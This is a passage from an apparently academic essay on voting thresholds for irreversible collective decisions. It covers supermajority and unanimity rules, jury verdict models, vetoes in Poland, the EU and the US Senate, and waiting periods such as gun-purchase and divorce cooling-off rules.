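*Complexities of Majority Voting* explains that when a group chooses among more than two options, there may be no majority that shares the same preferences. Suppose a convention is considering three draft constitutions. A third of the members rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever draft the convention adopts, two thirds of the members would prefer another. Making adoption final prevents the convention from replacing one draft with another indefinitely, but the order of the votes then decides which draft it is left with.

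In 1988 the economists Caplin and Nalebuff showed that a 64% threshold rules out such cycles under certain assumptions. They represent each option as a point in a space of policies, where one axis might be the president's powers and another the regions' share of taxes. Every voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. There are many voters, and the density of their ideal points is concave over a convex region, so the points may thin out towards the edges but don't form separate clumps.

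When people vote between two options, a straight line separates those closer to one from those closer to the other. Under these assumptions, the side that contains the average ideal point always has at least 1/e of the voters, or about 36.8%. A proposal that wins more than 63.2% (rounded up to 64%) must therefore have the average point on its side, so it is closer to the average than the option it replaces. Every successful change moves the group closer to the average, so the group can never return to an option it has left, and an option at the average cannot lose. The result holds for any number of policy dimensions.

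The 64% rule relies heavily on the assumption that opinion forms a single mass. The three equal camps in the convention break this assumption, and a 64% threshold does not prevent the cycle because their majorities are 66.7%. The rule is least reliable for polarised electorates, where Moldovanu and Rosar's case for a supermajority was stronger. The closeness of 63.2% to Messner and Polborn's 63.6% is a coincidence, not extra evidence for a threshold of about 64%, because the two figures are answers to different questions.

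### The cost of being wrong

When a vote concerns a question with a right answer, such as whether a dam is safe to fill, a high threshold can guard against the worse of the two possible mistakes. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, builds on a formula by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet to work out how many votes this takes.

Suppose that wrongly acting is k times as bad as wrongly refusing. The group should then act only if acting is at least k times as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose too that the odds are even before the vote, and that each voter independently gets the answer right with probability p, which is above one half. Each vote for acting multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes therefore cancel, and a margin of m votes gives odds of (p/(1 − p))^m. These odds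 reach k when

m ≥ ln k / ln(p/(1 − p))

With p = 0.6, each vote in favor multiplies the odds by 1.5. If k = 99, the group needs to be 99% sure. The formula then gives 11.3, so votes in favor must outnumber votes against by at least 12.

| Number voting | Narrowest sufficient result | Share voting for |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 to 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 56 to 44 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 506 to 494 | 50.6% |

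The formula does not include the number of voters, so the same margin is enough in a group of any size, although the percentage differs. Under a two-thirds rule, the level of certainty required would instead vary greatly with group size. A vote of 8 to 4 gives odds of only about 5 to 1, while 66 to 33 gives odds of more than 600,000 to 1. The rule would also block nearly every correct decision to act in large groups, because when acting is right, only about 600 of 1,000 voters will vote for it, short of the 667 needed.

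The required margin depends on how reliable the voters are. For the same 99% certainty, List's figures are 115 votes if each voter's probability of being right, p, is 0.51, 23 if it is 0.55 and only 3 if it is 0.9. The margin also depends on how likely it was, before the vote, that acting was right. If p is 0.6, lowering that probability from one half to one in a thousand raises the margin from 12 to 29.

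Few constitutions require a fixed margin of votes. Three quarters of the American states must ratify a constitutional amendment. With 13 states this meant at least 10 to 3, a margin of 7, and with 50 it means 38 to 12, a margin of 26. If the states' votes were independent evidence about whether an amendment is good, the requirement would have become much stricter as the country grew. List (2003) uses this example in *What is special about the proportion?* to ask when a fixed percentage would be right. Each vote's weight as evidence would have to halve whenever the group doubled in size. People may well take less care in a larger group, but their votes are unlikely to lose weight at exactly that rate. If they did lose weight at that rate, larger groups would also lose their main advantage, because adding voters would no longer bring the majority ever closer to certainty of being right.

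Shared errors change the calculation more than anything else. Real voters read the same reports and listen to the same people, so they tend to be wrong together. Suppose a report everyone relies on has a 5% chance of being misleading, in which case each voter is right only 40% of the time. A large majority for acting could mean that the report is sound and acting is right, or that the report is misleading and acting is wrong. Since a sound report is 19 times as likely as a misleading one, the odds that acting is right never rise above 19 to 1, however large the margin, so no vote could meet a standard of 99 to 1.

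Shared errors can also make a percentage a better measure than a fixed margin. Suppose that, in a very large electorate, acting gets 60% of the vote on average if it is right and 40% if it is wrong. Campaigns and news also shift the whole electorate's vote up or down, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A result of 50.6% is then only weak evidence that acting is right, with odds of about 1.6 to 1, even if the margin is many thousands of votes. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 56% of the vote, or 73% if the standard deviation is 10 points, however many people take part. A fixed margin therefore suits a panel whose members judge separately, while a percentage better suits an electorate that shares its sources of information.

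The margin is also not a sufficient guide if voters recognise bad proposals more easily than good ones, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews later results that replace Condorcet's assumptions with more suitable ones. None of these results helps if the question has no right answer, which may be true of a vote on secession, where people value different things. List accepts that a fixed percentage can then be justified on other grounds, such as giving minorities of a certain size a veto.

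### Whether any particular number is arbitrary

According to Qvortrup and Trueblood, the political theorist Schwartzberg objects that even if there are good reasons to require more than half the votes, they do not favour two thirds over three fifths or three quarters. In a 2005 referendum in British Columbia, 57% of voters supported a new electoral system, but the proposal failed because the law required 60%. Its supporters could fairly ask why the threshold was not 55%. Rousseau, an early advocate of supermajority rules, suggested three quarters for legislation and two thirds for matters of state, but added that these were only examples.

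Qvortrup and Trueblood accept that the right threshold is indeterminate but deny that this undermines supermajority rules. They would judge each threshold by whether it gives all groups equal standing in the political community, and they expect the answer to vary with the country and the question being decided. This test can rule out some thresholds, such as one that stops a linguistic minority from gaining rights that similar minorities already have, but it does not help a drafter choose between 60% and 65%.

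The formal derivations narrow the choice further, but only for a group that can estimate its stakes, the value of waiting or the reliability of its voters, and people will disagree about all of these. A better answer to Schwartzberg is that setting the threshold in advance often matters more than which threshold is chosen within a reasonable range. Messner and Polborn's payoffs barely change as the threshold rises above two thirds. Qvortrup and Trueblood add that arguing after a vote about what counts as a majority is far more dangerous than missing a threshold that everyone knew beforehand. A convention such as two thirds can settle beforehand what counts as a majority, even if 65% would have worked as well.

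This answer does not cover Schwartzberg's hardest case, an Indigenous group that cannot secure rights for its language because the constitution requires a supermajority. The group has much to gain, and most other voters have little to lose. If the average gain is three times the average loss, the formula for unequal stakes gives a threshold of 25%, so even a simple majority would be too demanding. The group's complaint is then that the rule protects the wrong side, and choosing a different supermajority would not fix that.

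## Unanimity, vetoes and treaties

A unanimity rule avoids the need to choose a percentage. It seems like a natural safeguard for irreversible choices because any member can block a decision they oppose. But one member can also stop a change that everyone else needs, or demand concessions for agreeing to it.

### Consent as a test

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the classic case for unanimity in 1896. He wanted parliament to vote on each item of spending together with the taxes that would pay for it, and to pass it only with nearly everyone's agreement. If a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost will leave everybody better off, so if no such division exists, the project is not worth having.

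Suppose three residents consider a bridge that costs 90.

| Resident | Value of the bridge | Gain with equal taxes of 30 | Tax under a different division | Gain under that division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| B | 35 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| C | 20 | −10 | 15 | 5 |

Under simple majority, A and B can pass the equal taxes at C's expense. Under unanimity they have to offer C a lower tax, which they can afford because the bridge is worth 120 in total. If it were worth only 80, no division of the taxes could win all three votes, although equal taxes might still win two.

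The economists Buchanan and Tullock developed this idea into a theory of voting rules in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person who chooses a rule without knowing which decisions it will produce, and who expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions will impose on that person. They are highest when any one member can act for the whole group, since each would order repairs to their own street at everyone's expense, and they fall as more people have to agree. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that external costs disappear entirely only when everyone must consent. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise as more people have to agree and climb steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the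 two costs.

The total varies with the kind of decision. When a decision could take away property or other individual rights, Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity and to prefer no collective action without it. Many irreversible decisions could take away such rights.

### Why there may be no single best rule

The theory's usual diagram shows a U-shaped total with one lowest point. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, points out that this depends on the shapes of the two curves. The table shows the total for three invented pairs of curves, where x is the share of the group that has to agree. At x = 0%, people act on their own.

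| External costs and decision-making costs | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100(1 − x)² and 100x² | 100 | 62.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 100 |
| 100(1 − x²) and 100(2x − x²) | 100 | 137.5 | 150 | 137.5 | 100 |
| 100(1 − x) and 100x | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In all three pairs, external costs fall from 100 to 0 and decision-making costs rise from 0 to 100. Under the first pair, simple majority is the best rule. Under the second, it is the worst, and private action and unanimity are equally good. Under the third, all rules are equally good, so the group needs some other reason to choose one.

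Nguyen's case for the second pair is partly convincing. Buchanan and Tullock themselves say that external costs can stay high until close to unanimity when rights are at stake. Nguyen adds that each further vote may get easier to win, because people join a proposal that many others already support. That may be true in the middle of the range, but the last few people a group needs are often the hardest to win over.

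The external-cost curve may also reach zero well before unanimity. In *The Value of Formalism*, Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) simulated votes by 100 people, of whom 35 tended to lose from a proposal, 30 to break even and 35 to gain. A typical voter's expected loss was slightly over 0.1 when a proposal needed fewer than 45 votes to pass, fell sharply between 45 and 55, and was close to zero above 55. In this simulation, a modest supermajority protects people about as well as unanimity because such evenly balanced proposals almost never get that many votes. But a proposal that benefits 80 people and ruins 20 would still pass under a three-quarters rule.

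### Holdouts

Unanimity gives everyone a reason to bargain. The bridge produces a surplus of 30, and each resident can demand a large part of it as the price of a yes vote. If all three hold out for 15, their demands total 45 and the bridge isn't built. Buchanan and Tullock describe each voter's consent as a monopoly over something essential, and expect the most stubborn voters to be paid the most.

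When a group needs less than full agreement, it can replace a member who asks for too much. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of American towns where owners of 20% of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. A developer needs the consent of owners of 80%, which is much easier to get than everyone's consent because no single owner is indispensable.

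Even without bargaining, unanimous agreement becomes less likely as a group grows. If each of 27 members independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, all 27 will accept about 25% of the time, while at least 22 will accept more than 99% of the time.

Experiments support the prediction about bargaining. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had groups bargain under majority rule and under unanimity, with a cost for delay. Individuals rejected more offers under unanimity, which added to the delay that comes from needing more people to agree. In a follow-up, groups more often failed to agree under unanimity and when they were large. Many people turned down offers below an equal share, and proposers in large groups asked for more for themselves. Some refusals may therefore have come more from a sense of fairness than from a calculated attempt to get a better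 deal.

Parisi and Klick point out in *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003) that when bargaining involves transaction costs, a unanimity rule can defeat a proposal that every member favours in principle. If members could pay one another and bargain without those costs, the voting rule would not affect the outcome.

Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, objected to the standard by which Buchanan and Tullock judged rules and preferred the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which a change is worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. If nine people gain 10 each and one loses 5, the change passes this test, but unanimity blocks it unless somebody compensates the tenth person. By this standard, blocking a good change is as real a harm as passing a bad one, and unanimity blocks many good changes.

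Buchanan and the economist Arrow both wrote critical replies, according to Sauermann (2012). The dispute depends largely on whether anyone can measure gains and losses without asking for consent. Wicksell's followers doubt it, since people can exaggerate what they stand to lose. The further argument that people should reveal the truth by bargaining is weak when bargaining itself rewards exaggeration. Irreversible losses strengthen the case for requiring consent, because hypothetical compensation is a poor justification for them. Money can make up for a higher tax, but it cannot compensate an executed prisoner, and a person who loses a citizenship may not regard any sum as enough.

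Whether people consent also depends on what is proposed. In *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto*, Dougherty and Edward (2005) found that when proposals were drawn at random, majority rule was almost always better than unanimity at reaching outcomes that nobody could improve on without harming somebody else. Wicksell's argument, by contrast, assumes that someone will keep redrafting the proposal until it suits everyone.

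### Unanimous juries

Bargaining is less of a problem for a jury, whose members mostly want the right verdict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that requiring all twelve jurors to agree can make wrongful convictions more likely, even though the rule appears to protect the innocent.

In the model, a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror has private evidence that points the right way with probability p, and wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above q. Under unanimity, one vote against conviction acquits the defendant. One example has 12 jurors, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9.

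When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if the other 11 all vote to convict. If those 11 are following their own evidence, the odds of guilt are about a million to one (4¹⁰), even after allowing for the one juror's contrary evidence. A juror whose evidence suggests innocence should therefore still vote to convict. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the jury vote*, Feddersen describes this as delegating the decision from one juror with limited information to the group.

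If everybody reasoned this way, however, the other 11 votes would contain no information, and the juror should go back to their own evidence. The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors with evidence of guilt always vote to convict, and those with evidence of innocence do so with a probability s that makes them indifferent:

((p + (1 − p)s)/((1 − p) + ps))¹¹ × (1 − p)/p = q/(1 − q)

The left side is the odds of guilt when the 11 other jurors vote to convict and the juror's own evidence suggests innocence. The right side is the odds the juror requires to convict. With the values above, s is 0.58. Each of the 12 jurors then votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.66, so the chance of a unanimous conviction is 0.66¹², or about 0.7%. If all jurors followed their own evidence, that chance would be less than one in 200 million.

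The same method gives the results for other thresholds.

| Votes needed to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 12 | 0.7% | 65% |

Raising the number of votes needed to convict from seven to eight protects innocent defendants, but requiring twelve makes both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals more common than requiring seven. Under unanimity, adding jurors raises the share of innocent defendants convicted towards 0.8%, while under any fixed percentage below 100 it shrinks both errors towards zero.

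The model leaves out two features of real trials. A jury that cannot agree usually causes a mistrial, not an acquittal, so a lone dissenter passes the question to another jury. Jurors also talk before they vote, and if they want the same thing, they have good reason to share their evidence. Coughlan added each feature to the model in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) and found general conditions under which jurors do best to vote honestly. When they do, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. The paradox therefore applies best to bodies whose members vote without conferring and where one refusal is final.

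Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six. Each person saw one piece of evidence, which was right 70% of the time, and wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals were equally costly. When conviction requires a unanimous vote and there is no discussion, the theory predicts that people with evidence of innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The actual rates were about a third in groups of three and about half in groups of six. Many people voted against their own evidence, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had expected.

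However, groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain the difference by adding random mistakes to the theory. Without mistakes, the theory predicts that a group of six will wrongly convict 19% of the time under unanimity and 7% of the time if four votes are enough. If people with evidence of innocence vote to convict a third of the time, the rate under unanimity drops to 2%, because all six votes are needed. Under the four-vote rule, the rate rises from 7% to 24% if one in five people with evidence of innocence votes to convict by mistake. Unanimity therefore protects innocent defendants from careless voters better than the theory predicts.

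### A majority with a veto

Under ordinary unanimity, a no vote both signals that a member's information is against a proposal and blocks it. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) propose separating the two. Each member can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, and a proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it. In a World Economic Forum article (2015), they call a version of this "unanimity with constructive abstention", in which members with doubts abstain and only a vote against is a veto.

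If the twelve jurors need seven votes to convict and each has a veto, a juror with evidence of innocence can vote no without deciding the case alone. Jurors who want the right verdict have no reason to use the veto, so the error rates are the same as under a seven-vote rule without one. A member can still veto a proposal that would harm them regardless of the evidence. Bouton and colleagues prove that such rules are at least as good for every member as ordinary unanimity rules, and better for some.

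*Unanimous rules in the laboratory* (2016) tested majority rule with a veto and found that it did better than unanimity. The wording of the options also affected how people voted, so a group that adopts the rule should choose the name of the veto option carefully. The rule suits groups whose main difficulty is pooling information. It doesn't prevent holdouts, because a member can still threaten a veto to get a better deal.

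### Death sentences

An execution cannot be reversed, and American states differ on how many jurors must vote for a death sentence. Most states that keep the death penalty require all twelve, while Alabama accepts ten. Florida accepted a simple majority until 2016, when the United States Supreme Court struck down its sentencing procedure for giving too much of the fact-finding to judges. The state then required ten votes, and from 2017 it required all twelve.

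Florida requires a unanimous jury to convict someone of a serious crime, but not to recommend an execution. In 2022 a jury voted nine to three to recommend death for a man who had murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland. Because the vote was not unanimous, he received a life sentence. The legislature responded in 2023 with a law letting a jury recommend death by eight votes to four, though the judge may still choose life. Florida's highest court had made such a law possible in 2020 by ruling that a jury needs to be unanimous only in finding at least one aggravating factor, such as an especially cruel killing. The law was still in force at the start of 2026.

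If thresholds existed only to protect against irreversible mistakes, this would be the wrong way round, because a court can release a prisoner who turns out to be innocent only if the prisoner is still alive. Supporters of the law answer that guilt is already settled by the time of sentencing, and that one juror who opposes the death penalty on principle should not decide the outcome. This is the holdout problem again, except that the juror isn't seeking anything in exchange for agreeing.

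Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument supports the law less than it might seem to. In most states a single vote for life settles the sentence, as a single vote to acquit settles the verdict in their model. But when sentencing, jurors mainly judge what a person deserves, so other jurors' votes are not evidence in the way they are on a question of fact. Real jurors also deliberate before voting, while those in the model do not.

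Courts have cleared 30 people on Florida's death row, more than in any other state. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that at least one juror had voted for a life sentence in most of the cases where the jury's vote is known. This is weak evidence for requiring unanimity at sentencing, because split recommendations were common in Florida at the time. The cases also show a limit of unanimity, since the juries had unanimously found these defendants guilty.

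### Poland's liberum veto

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any deputy in the parliament, the Sejm, could halt a session by objecting. This right is known as the liberum veto. The Sejm treated the laws of a session as one package, so a single objection cancelled everything it had agreed. A deputy first used the veto to end a session in 1652. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, about a third passed no laws, and in the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one session passed any.

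Foreign governments had the most to gain from the veto. A neighbour that wanted to keep the Commonwealth weak needed to bribe only one deputy, and Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to preserve the veto. The rule made obstruction very easy, but it was not the only cause of the paralysis. The Sejm had sought unanimity for generations before 1652 without being paralysed, and powerful nobles and foreign armies also played a part.

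Deputies could get round the veto by forming a confederation, an emergency league that voted by majority. In 1773 a confederated Sejm, under pressure from foreign troops, approved the first partition, which took about a third of the country's territory. The veto had blocked taxes and army reforms, but it did not prevent this loss. Another confederated Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of May 1791, but Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the rest of the country by 1795.

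### The European Union

All 27 member states of the European Union must agree to change its main treaties, and each must then ratify the change by its own procedure, which sometimes includes a referendum. Governments have signed five major treaties since 1992, and four of them were rejected by voters in at least one country.

| Treaty | Rejected by | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Maastricht | Denmark, 1992 (50.7% against) | Denmark obtained exemptions and voted yes in 1993 |
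| Nice | Ireland, 2001 (53.9% against) | Ireland obtained a declaration on neutrality and voted yes in 2002 |
| Constitutional Treaty | France and the Netherlands, 2005 (54.7% and 61.5% against) | Governments abandoned it and moved much of its content to the Lisbon Treaty |
| Lisbon | Ireland, 2008 (53.4% against) | Ireland obtained guarantees and voted yes in 2009 |

Only the Amsterdam Treaty met no such rejection. The unanimity requirement delayed change by a year or more each time and led to concessions for the country that refused, but it permanently blocked only one treaty, and most of that treaty's content survived. This is partly because countries can vote again, and a treaty needs only one yes from each.

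Governments can also proceed without a state that refuses to agree. When Britain refused in December 2011 to accept new budget rules in the European Union's treaties, 25 of the other 26 member states put them in a separate treaty. It took effect once 12 countries that used the euro had ratified it.

As of 2026, most EU foreign-policy decisions still require unanimity. Formal votes are a poor measure of how often this blocks action, because governments rarely force a vote they expect to lose. The clearest recent examples involve Hungary. In 2022 it made the other members drop the head of the Russian Orthodox Church from a sanctions list. In December 2023 it blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, which it accepted seven weeks later. At the same summit, its prime minister left the room so that the other 26 could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. The day before, the European Commission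 had released about €10 billion in frozen funds for Hungary. The Commission said Hungary had carried out the required court reforms, while critics called the money a payment to avoid a veto.

The treaties provide ways around a refusal, including constructive abstention, in which a state need not apply a decision but accepts that the Union is bound by it. The decision fails if the states abstaining this way make up at least a third of the members and at least a third of the population. Hungary abstained constructively in 2022 when the Union set up a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers. Constructive abstention resembles the rule that Bouton and colleagues recommend, and it works when a government objects to taking part more than to the decision itself.

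Another method is to find a legal basis that does not require unanimity. The Union had to renew its freeze on Russian central bank assets every six months, which gave each government a regular chance to end it. In December 2025 the member states used an economic emergency clause to extend the freeze indefinitely by a qualified majority, which requires 55% of the states with 65% of the population. Hungary and Slovakia objected. If the states take no decision, the freeze now continues instead of lapsing.

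The leaders of the member states could also move more foreign-policy decisions to qualified majority voting without a new treaty, but only by a unanimous vote, so any government could block the change and keep its veto.

### Treaties in the United States Senate

The United States does not require unanimity to approve treaties, but 34 of 100 senators can block one if all are present. The Senate has approved more than 1,500 treaties since 1789 and voted down only about twenty. Several of those were important, including the Treaty of Versailles, which would have brought the United States into the League of Nations. In March 1920 it won a majority of 49 to 35 but fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

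The number of treaties the Senate rejects understates the effect of the two-thirds rule, because presidents often do not ask for a vote they would lose. The Senate took 37 years to approve the convention against genocide, which President Truman sent to it in 1949. It has never held a final vote on the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it received in 1994. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition to that convention, enough to block approval.

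Presidents can also use executive agreements, which do not need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Some rest on the president's own powers, and others on a law that both houses of Congress pass by simple majority. Since the Second World War, more than nine in ten American international agreements have taken one of these forms. In November 1993 the Senate approved the law for the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38, and the agreement took effect. In December 2012 the United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people received the same vote but failed, because it had come to the Senate as a treaty and needed two thirds.

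The alternative route has also been used for an irreversible decision. In June 1844 the Senate rejected a treaty to annex Texas by 35 votes to 16. Supporters then reintroduced the annexation as a joint resolution, which needed only simple majorities, and it passed the Senate by 27 to 25 in early 1845. The Civil War later settled that Texas could not leave the Union.

Agreements made without Senate approval are usually easier to abandon. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and President Trump took the country out in 2020. President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. But the Constitution does not say who may end a treaty, and presidents have also withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties on their own. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and President George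 W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 after giving the six months' notice the treaty required.

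## Waiting periods, repeated approval and the right to leave

President Bush gave six months' notice before the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The notice gave Russia time to prepare, though it gave nobody the power to stop the withdrawal. Waiting-period rules like this one require a delay rather than more votes, and a group can combine them with any voting threshold. A delay can do four things, and each can fail for its own reasons.

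| What a delay can do | Typical rule | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Let strong feeling pass | A cooling-off period before a divorce | The feeling outlasts the wait, or was never the reason for the choice |
| Bring in information | An interval between readings of a bill | Nobody learns anything, or people learn only which side they are on |
| Change who decides | An election between two votes | The election turns on other questions or returns the same majority |
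| Let losers prepare or leave | Notice before leaving a treaty | They cannot leave, or need longer than the wait allows |

### Letting strong feeling pass

Some of the best evidence on cooling-off periods comes from gun sales. Many American states have at some time made handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before collecting the weapon. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared changes in deaths from 1970 to 2014 in states that introduced a wait with changes in other states. It found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 fewer deaths a year in an average state.

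States that choose a waiting period may differ from others in ways that also affect violence. Luca and colleagues therefore looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day waiting period on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. Gun homicides fell by 17% in those states too, after allowing for the background checks that the law also required. Killings without guns did not change significantly, so people do not seem to have switched weapons.

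The effect on suicide is less certain. Luca and colleagues found 7–11% fewer gun suicides over the whole period, but the result did not hold when they accounted for each state's own long-term trend. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found a 12% fall, with larger effects where the wait was longer. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* describes research by Arnold and Priestley that found a smaller effect, about 5%. The laws had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, presumably because buyers near a border can avoid the wait by crossing it.

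Some of the figures from Hadah and colleagues are hard to explain by the waiting period alone. They estimate that gun suicides fell by 37% among white people, who account for most such deaths, but by only 12% overall, and these two estimates are hard to reconcile. After states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5%, but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. A gun law should have little effect on other methods, so something else probably changed in those states at the same time. The homicide finding is firmer because two different comparisons support it.

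Divorce by agreement is closer to a collective choice, since two people must act together. China introduced a cooling-off period for these divorces in January 2021. According to Chambers' *Family Law 2026* (2026), either spouse can withdraw the application within 30 days. Both must then appear together within the next 30 days, or the application lapses. The rule combines a waiting period with a second approval and gives each spouse a veto.

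Divorces fell sharply at first. There were 296,000 in the first quarter of 2021, 72% fewer than in the previous quarter, according to Sixth Tone's *Cool-Off Period Greatly Lowers Divorce Rate, China Says* (2021). But ISDP's *China’s Drastic Drop in Divorce Rates* points out that many couples had hurried to divorce before the rule began. Also, nobody who applied in January could finish before the end of the month.

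The longer record is also hard to interpret. *The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* (2024) attributes a fall of about 2.6 million divorces a year to the rule. That is more than the whole drop from 4.04 million in 2019 to 2.1 million in 2022, and the national estimate uses only seven annual figures from a period that includes the pandemic. Registered divorces then rose to 2.62 million in 2024, according to Cheng (2025) in *China records 6.1m marriage registrations in 2024*. Li (2026) gives a figure of 622,000 for the first quarter of 2026 in *China Q1 marriages fall to 1.697 million; divorces edge down*, more than twice the number five years earlier. Couples can also divorce in court, where the 30-day rule does not apply. Yicai Global (2025) put all divorces in 2024 at 3.5 million, about 900,000 more than the registered total.

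South Korea offers a better test, because its local courts adopted a cooling-off period at different times from 2004, before it became national law. *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee 2013) used these differences in timing and found that the wait lowered the divorce rate. *Between Calm and Passion* (Wie and Kim 2015) found that more couples cancelled their applications while the number who applied stayed the same, which suggests that the wait made people reconsider. Wie and Kim estimated that divorces fell by about 9%. The fall lasted, whereas it would have reversed if the wait had only postponed divorces.

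But a fall in divorces does not necessarily mean that couples are making better decisions. In China, one spouse can withdraw the application against the other's wishes, and the totals do not separate these cases from those in which both spouses changed their minds. Critics of the Chinese rule worried especially about victims of domestic violence, though officials replied that victims could go to court. Mostow (2025), in *How “Cooling Off” Periods Endanger The Vulnerable*, makes a similar objection to American laws that require couples to live apart before divorcing, and argues that no good evidence shows these laws promote reconciliation. Long waits also delay remarriage, which matters for women whom divorce has left poor. In *Can’t Wait Any Longer?*, Wong (2021) found that older people remarried more often when American states cut their waiting periods to 18 months or less.

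Bargaining experiments give mixed results on the effects of waiting. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Grimm and Mengel, in *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), found that fewer than 20% of people accepted low offers at once, but 60–80% did after waiting about ten minutes. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, in *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015), had people wait 24 hours in an internet experiment. Refusals became less common when people were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they were dividing cash. Accepting an unfair offer is not always the better choice, so a lower refusal rate does not prove that the wait improved anyone's judgement.

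These results carry over to groups only in part, because a group's decision changes only if enough members change their votes. If one in ten supporters switches sides during a wait, a vote of 52 to 48 becomes about 47 to 53, while a vote of 70 to 30 becomes 63 to 37 and still passes. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States Congress authorised the use of military force by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. Waiting another week would probably not have reversed those votes, though it might have led to narrower wording.

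Members of a group also follow the same news and the same leaders, who can keep them angry for months, whereas usually nobody campaigns to prolong a private quarrel. A wait of a few days may therefore be enough for a gun buyer but far too short for an electorate.

### Bringing in information

A wait also gives people time to learn, which was the source of option value in the dam example. Learning in a group can go wrong even when useful information is coming, because members respond to what they expect others to do. In Messner and Polborn's model, groups did worse with the option to wait because people held out for a better moment. In other models, groups stop too early or too late.

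Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, model a group that watches evidence arrive and stops when enough members vote for one of two options. Under majority rule, one impatient member can make the whole group decide almost immediately. Suppose two of five members lean towards the first option, two lean towards the second, and the fifth is so impatient that they vote at any moment for whichever option looks better. Each pair needs only the fifth member's vote to win. Each pair also fears losing that vote when the next piece of evidence arrives, so it votes as soon as it has the fifth member's support.

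If the rule requires four votes, the impatient member's vote is not enough for either pair to win, so the group keeps learning. A very patient member can delay the others only if the rule requires unanimity. Chan and Suen acknowledge that a supermajority rule tends to make groups deliberate too long, but in their example nearly everyone except the impatient members prefers this to a rushed decision when the evidence is fairly balanced. A minimum waiting period could also prevent a rushed decision while it lasts, without giving a minority a veto afterwards.

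*Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg 2024) shows how groups can wait too long when two factions must both agree. Suppose two regions are considering a railway that would cost each of them 0.2 and bring a benefit of 1 to whichever region gets a new factory, so the two together would gain 0.6. There is a 60% chance that the factory is going to region A, in which case the firm may announce this at any time. If it is going to region B, the firm announces nothing before the vote. Neither region minds the delay itself.

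Each day without an announcement raises the chance that B will get the factory, so B wants to wait. A votes yes until its own chance of getting the factory falls to 20%, because below that its expected benefit is less than its cost. B therefore delays until that point. In 100 such cases, A gets the factory in 60 and B in 40. By the time A's chance has fallen to 20%, the firm has announced 50 of A's 60 wins, and B has blocked the railway in all 50. The regions build it in the other 50 cases, of which A wins 10 and B wins 40.

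| Procedure | Average gain for A | Average gain for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote today or never | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wait as long as B likes | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

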